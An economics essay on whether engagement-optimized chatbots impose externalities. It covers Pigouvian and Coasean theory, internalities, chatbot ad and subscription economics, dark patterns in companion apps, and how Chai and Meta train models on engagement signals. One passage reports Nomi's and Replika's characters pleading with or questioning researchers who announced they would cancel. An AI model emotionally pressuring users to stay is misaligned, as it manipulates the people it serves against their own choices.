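# Engagement-Optimized Chatbots as an Economic Externality

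## Externalities, internalities and the market for attention

An engagement-optimized chatbot is one that its maker has tuned so that people use it for longer or more often. Critics say that some of these chatbots harm users who lose sleep or come to depend on them, as well as the people around those users, and that the makers never pay for the damage. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone outside a transaction and the price does not reflect it. The term now appears in writing on chatbots and social media, sometimes with little argument that it fits. It may fit only part of the damage, because the person most exposed is usually the user, who chose to open the app and may be paying for it.

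Companies offer companion chatbots as friends, partners or characters with whom users have continuing relationships, and assistant chatbots as general-purpose tools for information and tasks. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (Eom, Renner and Chinn, 2026) classes Replika and Kindroid as companion chatbots and places Character.AI, where users create the characters, close to them. ChatGPT and Claude are assistant chatbots that people have also come to use for companionship, though they are not sold for that purpose. The distinction between products is therefore a poor guide to how people use them. Eom and colleagues recruited 20 long-term users of AI companions on Reddit, and in interviews these users named ChatGPT, Claude and Grok as well as dedicated companion apps.

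Engagement means measured use of a product, such as messages sent, session length or days active. Retention is the share of users who are still using the product a set number of days after they began. If 1,000 people start on the same day and 250 are still active thirty days later, thirty-day retention is 25%. Neither number measures what the user got out of the product. Someone who spends an hour arguing with a wrong answer scores higher on engagement than someone who gets a correct answer in one message and leaves.

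### The cost that the price leaves out

Suppose a brickworks pays for its clay, fuel and wages, but not for the extra laundry its smoke causes in the houses next door. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou used factory smoke as one of his examples in *The Economics of Welfare*, and counted among its costs the washing of clothes, the cleaning of rooms and the extra lamps that people burn under a dark sky. In the general case he described, one person provides a service to a second, who pays for it, and in doing so harms others who have no practical way to get compensation.

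The private marginal cost of a load of bricks is what one more load costs the brickmaker. The social marginal cost also includes what that load costs everyone else. Suppose bricks sell for $10 a load, each load is worth $10 to its buyer, and making it does $4 of damage to the neighbors' washing.

| Load fired that day | Private marginal cost | Smoke damage | Social marginal cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
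| First | $3 | $4 | $7 | $10 |
| Second | $5 | $4 | $9 | $10 |
| Third | $7 | $4 | $11 | $10 |
| Fourth | $9 | $4 | $13 | $10 |
| Fifth | $11 | $4 | $15 | $10 |

The brickmaker fires four loads, because the fourth costs him $9 and the fifth would cost him $11. But the third load uses up $11 of somebody's resources to make something worth $10, and the fourth uses up $13. Two loads would leave brickmaker, buyers and neighbors together $4 better off than if the kiln had stayed cold. Four loads leave them with nothing at all: the bricks are worth $40, and they cost the brickmaker $24 and his neighbors $16. This is the sense in which a market produces "too much" when producers ignore part of the cost. The best output in the example is still two loads and not zero, since the first two are worth making even after someone has paid for the laundry. (A Pigouvian levy, a charge equal to the uncounted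 cost of one more unit, would here be $4 a load.)

Two of Pigou's other examples bear more closely on chatbots. In the first, he would count the extra police and prisons that alcohol makes necessary as a cost of the alcohol trade. He leaves the drinker's own hangover out of that account. In the second, a landholder preserves game, and rabbits from his land overrun the land next door. Pigou treats this as an uncharged harm to the neighbor unless the two are landlord and tenant, in which case the rent adjusts to compensate. Whether the same damage is an externality therefore depends on whether the victim has a contract with the person responsible. Pigou adds that changing the contract between buyer and seller will not help with harm to outsiders, because they are not party to it.

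### When the person harmed is the customer

A chatbot's user does have a contract with the company. By the logic of the rabbit example, a user who foresees that the product will make her lose some sleep will value it less and pay less for it or use it less, so her decision already accounts for the lost sleep. This is the doctrine of consumer sovereignty, which holds that people are the best judges of their own welfare. *The economic rationale for intervention in the tobacco market* (Scollo and Greenhalgh, 2019) explains that the doctrine assumes buyers choose freely, have full information about the consequences, and bear all the costs and benefits of the choice. If all these conditions hold, there is no case for government to intervene.

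An internality is a cost that people impose on their future selves and fail to weigh when they choose. *Regulating Internalities* (Allcott and Sunstein, 2015) describes it with a small model. An action has a true value to a person, *v*, but she decides using a different figure, *d* = *v* − *b*, where *b* is a bias that may be positive, negative or zero. She goes ahead whenever *d* exceeds the price. Suppose an extra hour of late-night chat costs a user $2 in fees. The hour is worth $1 to her once the tired morning that follows is counted, but at midnight it looks worth $4, so *b* is −$3. She pays and ends up $1 worse off, while nobody outside the transaction loses anything. If an external cost replaces *b*, the algebra is the same as Pigou's, which is why Allcott and Sunstein speak of "externalities that individuals impose on themselves", though they grant that consumer bias is not a traditional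 market failure.

Harm to a buyer can still be a market failure under three conditions, which economists have studied most fully in the case of tobacco. The first is poor information. Scollo and Greenhalgh report that in surveys by Australian researchers from 2003 to 2005, only 44% of smokers agreed that smoking causes stomach cancer. The second is trouble with self-control. About 90% of smokers in high-income English-speaking countries regret having started, and the average forty-year-old smoker who began as a teenager has tried and failed to quit more than twenty times. The third is youth. Most smokers start young, and among American secondary-school students who smoked but believed they would quit within five years, fewer than two in five did. A presentation by Economics for Health (2017) gives a similar list: imperfect information, preferences that shift over time, and uptake in adolescence.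 Only the form of this argument carries over to chatbots, because the evidence on them is much newer and they can give useful answers, while cigarettes offer no comparable benefit.

Economists do not accept the three conditions equally. Hardly anyone disputes that a market can fail when sellers know more than buyers about a product's dangers. Self-control is more contentious. Brian Galle, in an abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Externalities, Internalities, and When to Use Nudges*, notes that there is less agreement over whether governments may correct internalities than externalities. Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley firmly oppose regulation to correct internalities. In a passage quoted in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Valuing Internalities in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2015), they write that such regulation rests on "some deficiency in the consumers themselves rather than any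 failure in the marketplace", and so separates policy from any objective notion of the public good.

Allcott and Sunstein answer by deferring to people's own choices. When those choices conflict, they give priority to the ones that were well informed, considered and active, and to long-run plans over impulses. If a user decides on Sunday to stop at eleven but is still typing at two on Tuesday, they would favor Sunday's decision. Their framework doesn't justify overruling an adult who has read the warnings, thought about them and still prefers to talk to a chatbot for four hours a night. This seems a fair reply to the charge of arbitrary paternalism, at least in principle. Mannix and Dudley's objection also looks strongest where sellers take their customers' weaknesses as given. If a seller can measure a weakness and tune the product to it, the seller is responsible for part of the deficiency.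 Whether this happens with any actual chatbot is an empirical question.

A large internality is easier to assume than to measure. American regulators projected that the fuel-economy standards for cars sold from 2011 to 2025 would bring $61 billion in reduced externalities and $475 billion in net private benefits. The second figure rested largely on the assumption that buyers neglect fuel costs. But Allcott and Sunstein report that when economists studied how used-car prices respond to gasoline prices, one team found that buyers account for 76% of future fuel costs, and two others found that they account for nearly all of them. Most of the projected gain therefore depended on a bias that may have been modest or absent. Estimates of the harm that chatbot users do to themselves could be too high for the same reason.

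### Why the parties do not simply strike a bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) argued that the Pigouvian account was wrong to ask how to restrain the person who does the harm, because restraint harms somebody too. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery shakes the consulting room of the doctor next door. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor but harm the confectioner. Coase concluded that "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm."

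He then argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would find the lesser harm by themselves. In the brickworks example, suppose the brickmaker has no legal duty to compensate his neighbors. The fourth load earns him $1 and costs them $4, so they could offer him $2 not to fire it and both sides would gain. The third load earns him $3, and they can pay him not to fire that one either. The second earns him $5, which is more than they would pay to stop it, so he fires it. Bargaining therefore ends at two loads, the efficient number. He also stops at two if the law makes him pay for the damage to the laundry. Coase's own example has a rancher's cattle straying onto a farmer's land, where a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, he pays $3 in damages for keeping that steer. If he isn't, he gives up the $3 the farmer would have paid him not to keep it. The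 steer costs him $3 in both cases, so the herd is the same size, but the legal rule affects who ends up richer.

Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining "very unrealistic", and much of the paper's later argument depends on dropping it. To strike a deal, people must find out whom to deal with, make their terms known, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. One farmer and one rancher can manage that, but smoke over a city affects so many people that reaching a bargain can cost more than the bargain would save.

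Chatbots are closer to Coase's example of factory smoke, which affects too many people for private bargaining to be practical, than to his example of cattle straying onto a neighbor's land. A company with millions of users offers them all the same terms, and no single user brings in enough revenue to justify negotiating over how it trains its model. Even if the company agreed to change its training, a user could not easily check that it had. Bargaining is harder for bystanders such as parents and spouses, who may not know that the chatbot is in use, have no account with the company, and would have to find others in their position before making an offer the company would consider. The internality is harder still to bargain over, because the person who bears the cost is the same user hours or months later, and she cannot negotiate with her earlier self. Coase would add that none of this proves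 the case for regulation, which has its own costs, sometimes higher than those of the harm. His argument also applies to the benefits, since a rule that makes a chatbot less absorbing takes something away from the people who were getting something good from it.

### Who is the customer when the product is free?

So far the user has been the buyer, but in much of the digital economy the money comes from advertisers. In a 1971 essay on organizations in an information-rich world, Herbert Simon wrote that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). Attention is scarce because people have limited waking hours and attending to one thing means not attending to others. Firms therefore compete for it, and many give their products away in exchange for attention, which they sell to advertisers. This is called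 the attention economy. In *Attention Capitalism*, the law professor John Newman (2026) puts the share of revenue from such sales at about 90% for Meta and X and 75% for Google. He cites an estimate that American adults spent well over 700 billion hours on attention-funded products in 2016, or more than seven hours a day each.

Paul de Bijl, in *Externalities in the attention economy*, a post on the website of the Dutch competition and consumer authority, argues that the real customers of an advertising-funded platform are advertisers and data buyers, and that users, whose attention is being sold, are third parties to the sale. On this reading, harm to users is an externality in the full sense, and harm to families or public debate is a further one. Popa-Wyatt (2026), in *To Curb Online Harm to Children, Tax Amplification*, likewise groups the costs that social media platforms impose on their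 users with the costs to parents, schools and health services.

De Bijl's argument is a good one for a service funded by advertising, though it proves less than it seems to. The user of a free app also trades attention for service and can walk away. De Bijl himself allows that many who understand the business model stay because the app is useful or because their friends are there. The argument also does not apply to a chatbot funded by subscriptions, where the user is plainly the customer and harm to her is an internality, an information failure, or nothing an economist would object to. Calling all of this harm an "externality" hides how harm to users differs from harm to bystanders. For users, one must also show that their choices were a bad guide to their own interests.

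In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon argue that attention is a commons, like a fishery or a shared pasture. To economists, a commons is rival, meaning that what one person takes another cannot have, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep takers out. Each taker considers only his own gain, and together they deplete the resource, an outcome Garrett Hardin named the tragedy of the commons in 1968. If attention is such a resource, every firm that takes more of it imposes a cost on everyone else who has a use for it.

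Attention is rival. Whether it is non-excludable is less clear, because a person can ordinarily shut a book or close an app. Belgroun and colleagues concede that individual attention is excludable in theory, but argue that in practice others can seize it, because it is nearly impossible to ignore someone shouting beside you and hard to ignore a notification. They add that anyone can compete for the pooled attention of a platform's users unless the platform has a way to exclude some of those competitors, such as banning or downranking a publisher. That exception weakens their argument considerably, because large platforms rank content constantly.

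The commons label fits chatbots less well. A chatbot conversation usually involves one person and one program, so there is no pooled audience for rival publishers to overuse. Newman relies on psychologists' distinction between attention that people direct by their own goals and attention that an outside stimulus draws. Typing a question into a chat window is a clear case of the first. A message that a companion app pushes to a phone during dinner is a case of the second, and there the claim that users cannot keep out whoever takes their attention has some force. Scholars also disagree about the alternative to a commons. Some would make attention each person's private property, which Newman rejects because attention is too social for individual rights to capture. Little in the case against chatbots depends on how that dispute is resolved. Rivalry for an hour of someone's evening does not by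 itself create an externality, just as two bakeries competing for the same lunch money owe each other nothing.

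## How chatbot revenue depends on continued use

Whether a company profits from another hour of chatbot use depends on how it charges and what the hour costs to serve. A social network can show one more post for almost nothing, but a chatbot company has to run a large model for every reply, so its computing bill grows with the conversation. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and used computing power estimated to have cost more than $9 billion, though some of that computing power must have gone into training models. ITPro's *OpenAI CFO teases new money-making plans* quotes Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, as saying that its ability to serve customers "directly tracks available compute". If computing is that scarce, serving a heavy user who pays nothing also takes up capacity that the company could have sold to somebody else.

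### What one more hour earns

In an example with invented figures, a user sends 30 messages an hour and each reply costs the company 1 cent, or 30 cents an hour. If the company relies on advertising, it shows an ad with every third reply and earns 4 cents per ad, or 40 cents an hour. If it charges a flat fee, the user pays $10 a month however much she types. If it charges by the message, she pays 2 cents per message, or 60 cents an hour.

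| Hours of use in a month | Profit from advertising | Profit from a $10 flat fee | Profit at 2 cents a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 | $7 | $3 |
| 30 | $3 | $1 | $9 |
| 60 | $6 | −$8 | $18 |
| Each extra hour | +$0.10 | −$0.30 | +$0.30 |

The invented company starts to lose money on the flat-fee subscriber at about 33 hours of use a month, or a little over an hour a day. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, puts average daily use of Character.AI as high as 93 minutes. A subscriber who used the chatbot that much would cost the company about $4 a month more than she paid.

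A company that sells flat plans therefore has a reason to ration them. OpenAI, for example, limits messages on both its free plan and its $8 Go plan, which has a larger allowance. The company wants flat-fee customers to renew. Someone who never opens the app will probably cancel, so the company needs her to come back, but not to stay long. This matters for the argument about harm because a user can be attached to a chatbot without spending many hours on it. A user who chats for ten minutes a day and can't bear to cancel is a better customer than one who chats for three hours.

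If computing costs fell, companies could profit from more hours of use. If a reply in the example cost a fifth of a cent, the flat-fee customer would stay profitable up to 167 hours a month, and an extra hour of advertising-funded chat would earn 34 cents instead of 10. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) point out in *Monetizing Intelligence* that the price of running models at a given level of ability has dropped sharply. In their model, though, a company responds to cheaper computing by supplying better answers, so the cost of an hour might not fall.

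Free use without ads loses 30 cents an hour in the example. A company may accept that loss because free users sometimes become subscribers, because their conversations can help train models, or because a large user count impresses investors. Claypool writes that companion companies have an incentive to maximize the number of users, the time they spend, and the sensitive personal information they divulge. The value of an extra hour of conversation as training data is hard to estimate, but the thousandth hour of small talk is presumably worth less than the first. Growth figures create a narrower incentive. OpenAI publishes weekly user counts and Character.AI has publicized monthly ones, and these figures count a person who opens the app once in the period the same as a person who uses it almost constantly.

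### Which chatbots carry advertising

ChatGPT is the largest chatbot to have adopted advertising. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), published in January, OpenAI said it would show labeled ads below answers to logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans and keep the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans ad-free. During the test, it would show no ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be, and none near topics such as health, mental health or politics. The test began on February 9. By October 21, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) kept the ads restricted to the Free and Go plans.

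OpenAI's advertising revenue is growing fast from a small base. The company reported in August that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in early December Friar gave a rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales. The $3 billion rate may be a seasonal peak. Even so, it is less than a tenth of the roughly $35 billion in total revenue that OpenAI has projected for 2026, though this is a rough comparison of a recent pace with a full year.

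Other large companies differ in whether and how they use their AI products for advertising. Ji and colleagues cite company documents showing that Google places ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and that Microsoft has ad formats built for its Copilot assistant. Meta uses people's conversations with its AI features to personalize the ads they see across its apps. In March 2026, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues noted in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* that Anthropic was keeping its products strictly ad-free.

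Whether longer conversations bring in more ad revenue depends on how advertisers pay. At launch, OpenAI charged $60 per thousand ad views with a minimum commitment of $200,000, according to the trade site PPC Land. Each ad shown earned 6 cents whatever the user did next, so more replies meant more money. By the end of August, most campaigns paid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). An hour spent choosing a laptop can produce several clicks, while an hour spent talking about a breakup will probably produce none. If the conversation turns to mental health, the January terms bar ads entirely, but OpenAI still pays for the computing. The long late-night conversations that worry critics most are therefore currently among the least valuable uses of ChatGPT for ad revenue.

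A conversation can also become valuable later. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that the ad system interprets a user's intent over several turns before it runs an auction among advertisers. Depending on the country and the user's settings, OpenAI may also draw on their wider ChatGPT history. A long history gives the system more information to use when the user wants to buy something, and someone who uses ChatGPT every day is more likely to be using it at that moment.

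### What OpenAI says about time spent

In January, OpenAI promised, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) had already rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. The same post said that the company pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes their return as a sign that the product is useful.

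OpenAI has rejected session length as a goal but has not rejected retention, and the second post comes close to endorsing it. The reasoning is sound for a tool like a calculator but weaker for a product that people can grow attached to, because retention figures don't show why users came back.

An opinion column from Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the time-spent pledge harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about advertising. Keeping it seems to cost OpenAI fairly little for now, because most advertisers don't pay for time and most revenue doesn't come from advertisers. That cost could become large as advertising grows. Axios (2026) reported that the media group WPP Media expects ads in generative AI to bring in $100 billion a year worldwide by 2030, with much of it going to OpenAI and Google.

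### When an ad costs more than it earns

A company that sells both ads and subscriptions has to consider that showing an ad today may lose it a subscriber next month. Zhang and colleagues model this as a repeated game. At each query by a free user, the company chooses between a reply with an ad and a reply without one. The user then reads the reply or goes elsewhere, perhaps to a rival. Each ad-free reply she reads adds to her good experience and makes her more likely to stay, while each reply she reads with an ad adds to her ad exposure and makes her more likely to leave. She subscribes once her good experience passes a threshold. Ad exposure lowers that threshold, because some people pay to make ads stop.

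The best policy is a cutoff rule. The company should show the ad only when

*R* × *P* ≥ *β* × (*W*<sub>free</sub> − *W*<sub>ad</sub>)

where *R* is what the ad earns if the user reads the reply, *P* is the chance that she reads it, and the two *W*s are what the company can expect to earn from her in future after each kind of reply. The discount factor *β* is below 1 and shrinks future money to its value today. The computing cost of the reply doesn't appear, since it is the same with or without an ad.

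Suppose, again with invented figures, that the ad earns 4 cents and the user reads the reply nine times in ten, so the left side is 3.6 cents. Suppose also that a subscriber brings in $10 a month after costs and that *β* is 0.95, the value Zhang and colleagues use in their simulation. Subscribers never leave in the model, so each is worth $10 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or $200. If leaving out the ad raises the chance that the user subscribes next month by one in 5,000, that alone is worth 3.8 cents today. This is more than 3.6 cents, so the company should leave out the ad. Real subscribers cancel, which would lower the $200, but Zhang and colleagues say that allowing for this does not change their main argument.

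The company shows more ads on queries that advertisers pay well for and fewer to users whom ads annoy. It also shows fewer when rivals are stronger, because irritated users can switch to them. For users who are close to subscribing, the more it costs to serve them for free, the more reason the company has to drop the ad, because an ad-free reply may persuade them to subscribe and so end that cost.

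Zhang and colleagues then simulated 500 users over 20 periods. A company that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users faster and signed up fewer subscribers. One that never showed ads gave up the most short-term revenue but ended with the best retention and the most subscriptions. The optimal policy fell between the two, and switching to ad-free replies late did not recover the gains from limiting ads throughout. These results illustrate the model's assumptions more than they test them. The assumption that ads drive people away most needs evidence, and an early report from OpenAI suggests otherwise. The company said in March 2026 that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. If this holds up, the optimal policy would include more ads.

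In the model, a patient company treats users better than a greedy one, but every ad-free reply that a user reads counts as a good experience. The model therefore leaves out users who keep coming back and are worse off for it. A company following the rule would protect retention whatever the reason people stayed, and it would treat heavy subscribers no differently from light ones, because each subscriber costs it the same fixed amount per period.

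### Why a limit on ads can help users when a ban would not

Ji and colleagues study how a company designs its whole range of plans when it can mix ads and fees. In their model, a monopolist chooses the answer quality, amount of advertising and price for each plan. Consumers, who differ in how much they value quality, pick a plan or none. Advertising makes answers less useful because sponsorship may bias a recommendation or a wary user may withhold details that the chatbot needs. If *q* is the quality supplied and *α* is the intensity of advertising on a scale from 0 to 1, the user gets useful quality of *q*(1 − *δα*), where *δ* is the share of quality lost when advertising is at its maximum. Better answers also make ads more valuable, since a chatbot that can identify what someone wants can match an ad to it. The company therefore has a reason to spend money on answer quality even for users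 who pay little or nothing.

In the typical outcome, the consumers who value quality least get fully ad-supported plans, those in the middle get some ads, and those who value it most pay for a plan without ads. Some people in the first group gain, because a company that relied on subscriptions alone would have given them nothing useful. Everyone in the other two groups loses. Premium subscribers get the same ad-free service as before, but the company can charge them more because the middle plans they could switch to have become worse.

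If a regulator caps the intensity of advertising, ads do less damage to answers, but they also bring in less of the income that made it worthwhile to give low-paying users good answers. Ji and colleagues work through a case in which a full load of ads destroys 90% of an answer's usefulness. For a consumer in the middle of the range, their formula for the quality supplied simplifies to 0.5 × *α*, so she gets nothing unless ads fund it. The last column of the table gives total consumer surplus, the value that all consumers together get from the service beyond what they pay.

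| Advertising allowed | Quality supplied to the middle consumer | Share left after ads | Useful quality she gets | Total consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (*α* = 1) | 0.50 | 10% | 0.050 | 0.032 |
| Cap at 0.78 | 0.39 | 30% | 0.116 | 0.049 |
| Ban (*α* = 0) | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.042 |

Under the cap, the company gives this consumer a worse model, but she gets more than twice as much use out of it. Consumers who value quality more also gain, because they can switch to a decent cheap plan, so the company has to offer them a better deal. A ban takes away the middle consumer's service, but the total is still higher than under unlimited advertising because the ban restores the plans of consumers who value quality more than she does. Between the cap and the ban, the total falls as the limit tightens below 0.78, then rises as the limit approaches zero.

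These parameters were chosen to show that a moderate cap can be best, not that it always is. When advertising leaves some users with no useful service, tightening the cap slightly from its maximum makes consumers worse off in total, because it cuts funding for serving people who were only just worth serving. Nobody has yet measured where actual chatbots fall. Still, the result is a reason for caution about blunt measures such as a tax on chatbot advertising, which would cut the same funding. The result does not address overuse, because in this model wanting more of the product never harms a consumer. The surplus figures therefore depend on taking people's choices at face value, which critics of engagement dispute.

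### How companion apps make money

Companion apps are a much smaller business. Claypool cites the analytics firm Appfigures, which counted 337 revenue-generating companion apps worldwide and projected that they would take in over $120 million in 2025, an average of roughly $356,000 per app. With so little revenue and a computing bill to pay, a typical app has good reason to charge in several ways at once.

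Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audited five chatbot apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They listed over 130 apps and picked the five with the most users among those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customize their characters. In November 2025 they followed a script to test each app on a factory-reset Android phone. They signed up, tried everything available without paying, then bought in-app currency and a subscription, explored the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. They also stayed away for 4 hours and then for 25 to see what the apps would send. Two researchers independently annotated the recordings of each app's free and paid use.

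They looked mainly for dark patterns, which they define as interface designs that steer users' choices or the information they receive to the company's benefit and at the users' expense. They recorded 276 instances. The largest group with a single theme was lopsided presentation, such as a big "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Every app let users start using a feature before telling them it cost money. In Paradot, a user who clicked to see her companion's supposed memories got a pitch to upgrade instead.

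All five apps sell an in-app currency, which makes it harder to keep track of real spending and leaves users with small balances they can only use by returning. Linky lets users gamble the currency on random card draws. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users some currency for their first visit each day, and Linky puts that reward on the subscription page, so users see the offer every time they collect it. The same three apps assign levels to the user's "relationship" with a character, and new levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. Linky and Paradot also give users currency for turning on notifications.

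An app's design can closely follow its source of income. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video ad whenever a user opens a chat, and it suggests similar characters when the user closes one. Ten short chats therefore bring in ten times as many ads as one three-hour chat, so an app paid this way gains more from users who switch chats often than from users who stay in one.

The audit covers only a new user's first encounters with each app. It contains no revenue figures, so it cannot show which features earn the most or whether they keep anyone on the app longer. The line between a dark pattern and ordinary marketing is also partly subjective. Annotators disagreed on about 6% of instances overall, but on 12% of those in an open-ended category that included pop-up ads and rewards for inviting friends.

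Most of these features belong to the app around the chatbot, and a company could add or remove them without changing the model. The characters' replies, however, are generated by the model. When the researchers announced that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character pleaded with them, saying in part, "I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Replika's character asked why they wanted to cancel. These were single messages, and an outside audit cannot establish whether a company trained its model to produce them, wrote them into its instructions, or got them from a model imitating how people talk when someone leaves.

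## How engagement signals enter model training

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, and Meta have each published an account of training chatbots to be more engaging. OpenAI has explained how user feedback contributed to a flawed ChatGPT update. These accounts cover a small part of the industry, but they are detailed enough to show how a user's tap on the screen leads to a change in the model.

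The company logs whether users answer each reply, ask for a different one, press thumbs-up or leave. It turns these actions into labels and trains a reward model to predict the label a new reply would get. The company can then have the chatbot draft several replies and send only the one with the highest predicted score, or it can train the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. It then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to one random group of users and the old version to another. The company releases whichever version does better, collects the new conversations and repeats the process.

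### Chai's rule for an engaging reply

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert et al., 2023) describes an early use of engagement signals in training at Chai. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J, an open language model, on novels because ordinary dialogue data had made it bland. Paying people to rank replies would have been slow and expensive, so they counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least *K* more messages after it. For example, if *K* is 2 and the user leaves after the sixth reply, the first four replies count as engaging.

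| Chatbot's reply | User messages that followed | Label if *K* = 1 | Label if *K* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | Engaging | Engaging |
| Second | 4 | Engaging | Engaging |
| Third | 3 | Engaging | Engaging |
| Fourth | 2 | Engaging | Engaging |
| Fifth | 1 | Engaging | Not engaging |
| Sixth | 0 | Not engaging | Not engaging |

The rule takes almost no effort to apply, and Chai had 50 million partial conversations to apply it to. But it doesn't account for why a conversation ended. If the sixth reply answered the user's question or persuaded her to go to bed, it gets the same label as a reply that bored her.

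Chai trained a small reward model on these labels and used it for best-of-*N* selection, in which the chatbot drafts *N* replies and the user sees only the one with the highest score. This did not change the chatbot itself. Conversations were about 14% longer with sixteen drafts than with four, but sixteen drafts took four times the computing, and an extra second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, so Chai kept to four.

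A chatbot's conversations were 51% longer on average with a reward model trained on 12 million labeled replies than without it. The test ran for about 12 hours on a mix of new and existing users. In the paper's abstract, which mentions groups of 10,000 new users, the gain is up to 70%, but the largest gain in the results section is 54%, part of which came from switching to a differently trained chatbot.

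To measure retention, Chai split new users into groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. One group used a chatbot with no reward model. The other groups used chatbots with reward models that predicted different things, including whether the user would press the button to get a different reply.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
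|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10 in 100 users of the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, the best reward model would raise that to 13.

Predicting whether the user would keep talking increased conversation length the most and retention the least. A company that sells flat-fee subscriptions wants customers to come back without staying long, so it would choose a different label from one that sells ads by the view. Users ask for a different reply when the first one is bad, so part of the rise in retention may come from fewer bad replies rather than from trapping people. GPT-J was a weak model even in 2023, so its replies had plenty of room to improve.

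Chai also asked some users for ratings from one to four stars, and about 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by about 1%, which was within the margin of error. The paper is a rough draft with a few results still marked "X", so I would trust the pattern in its retention table more than any single figure.

### Fifteen versions at Meta

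*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at Meta, which lets people create AI characters and share them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from its Llama 3.1 model, Meta built 15 versions of the model behind these characters between early 2024 and the spring of 2025. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterward. The stated goal was to improve the "breadth" and "depth" of engagement.

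Breadth is the share of days in the test period on which a user was active, averaged over everyone in the group, including people who never opened the product. Depth is the amount of use, such as messages sent, averaged over only the people who used the product. Suppose a seven-day test has four users. One is active every day and sends 100 messages, one is active on two days and sends 20, and two never open the product. Breadth is 9 active days out of 28, or 32%. Depth is 120 messages divided by the two active users, or 60.

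If a new version drives the second user away before she sends anything, breadth falls to 25%, but depth rises to 100. Depth can rise because light users have left, so it is hard to interpret without also looking at breadth.

Meta's loop begins with logs of real conversations. The company filters them for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3% of the sample. Paid annotators then see pairs of replies and choose the more engaging one. From these choices Meta trains a reward model that gives each reply a score *r*, using a standard formula for the chance that an annotator prefers reply A to reply B:

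chance = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>)

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the annotators' choices as well as possible.

Meta also trained models to predict user behavior, such as whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes. The second is Chai's rule with *K* set to 1 and a time limit added. To make training examples, Meta generated several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one if it passed a threshold. It trained the chatbot to imitate these replies, then used reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes replies and is adjusted to favor those that score well.

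The main reward thus came from paid annotators, not users. But the developers also took prompts from users' conversations, used predictions of users' reactions to help choose training examples, and judged whether a version had succeeded by users' activity.

Each live test lasted seven days and usually gave each version 10% of traffic. Before each test, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the new version's reply to the old one's. It calculated separate win rates for traffic from users and traffic from its own testers.

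| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% (±1.3) | +3.5% (±4.4) | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% (±1.0) | +1.4% (±4.5) | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% (±1.2) | +3.8% (±3.5) | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% (±1.0) | +18.2% (±2.5) | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% (±0.4) | −2.9% (±2.7) | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% (±0.6) | +19.4% (±2.3) | 58.8% | 57.3% |
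| 14 | +8.8% (±2.4) | +11.2% (±3.9) | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% (±0.5) | +5.0% (±1.0) | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements on both measures, but version 8's estimated effect on breadth was slightly negative, and only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 had statistically significant gains on both. The largest gain in breadth, 8.8%, and the largest in depth, 19.4%, came from different versions. At least one gain came from something other than better conversation. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and Nie and colleagues credit that feature with a 1.7% rise in breadth, about all that version gained on that measure.

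Still, several of these effects are large for a product that already had millions of users. A seven-day test cannot show whether the effects lasted, since people may use a new version more because it is new. Total engagement rose over the nine months after launch, but Nie and colleagues say the model updates were not the only reason.

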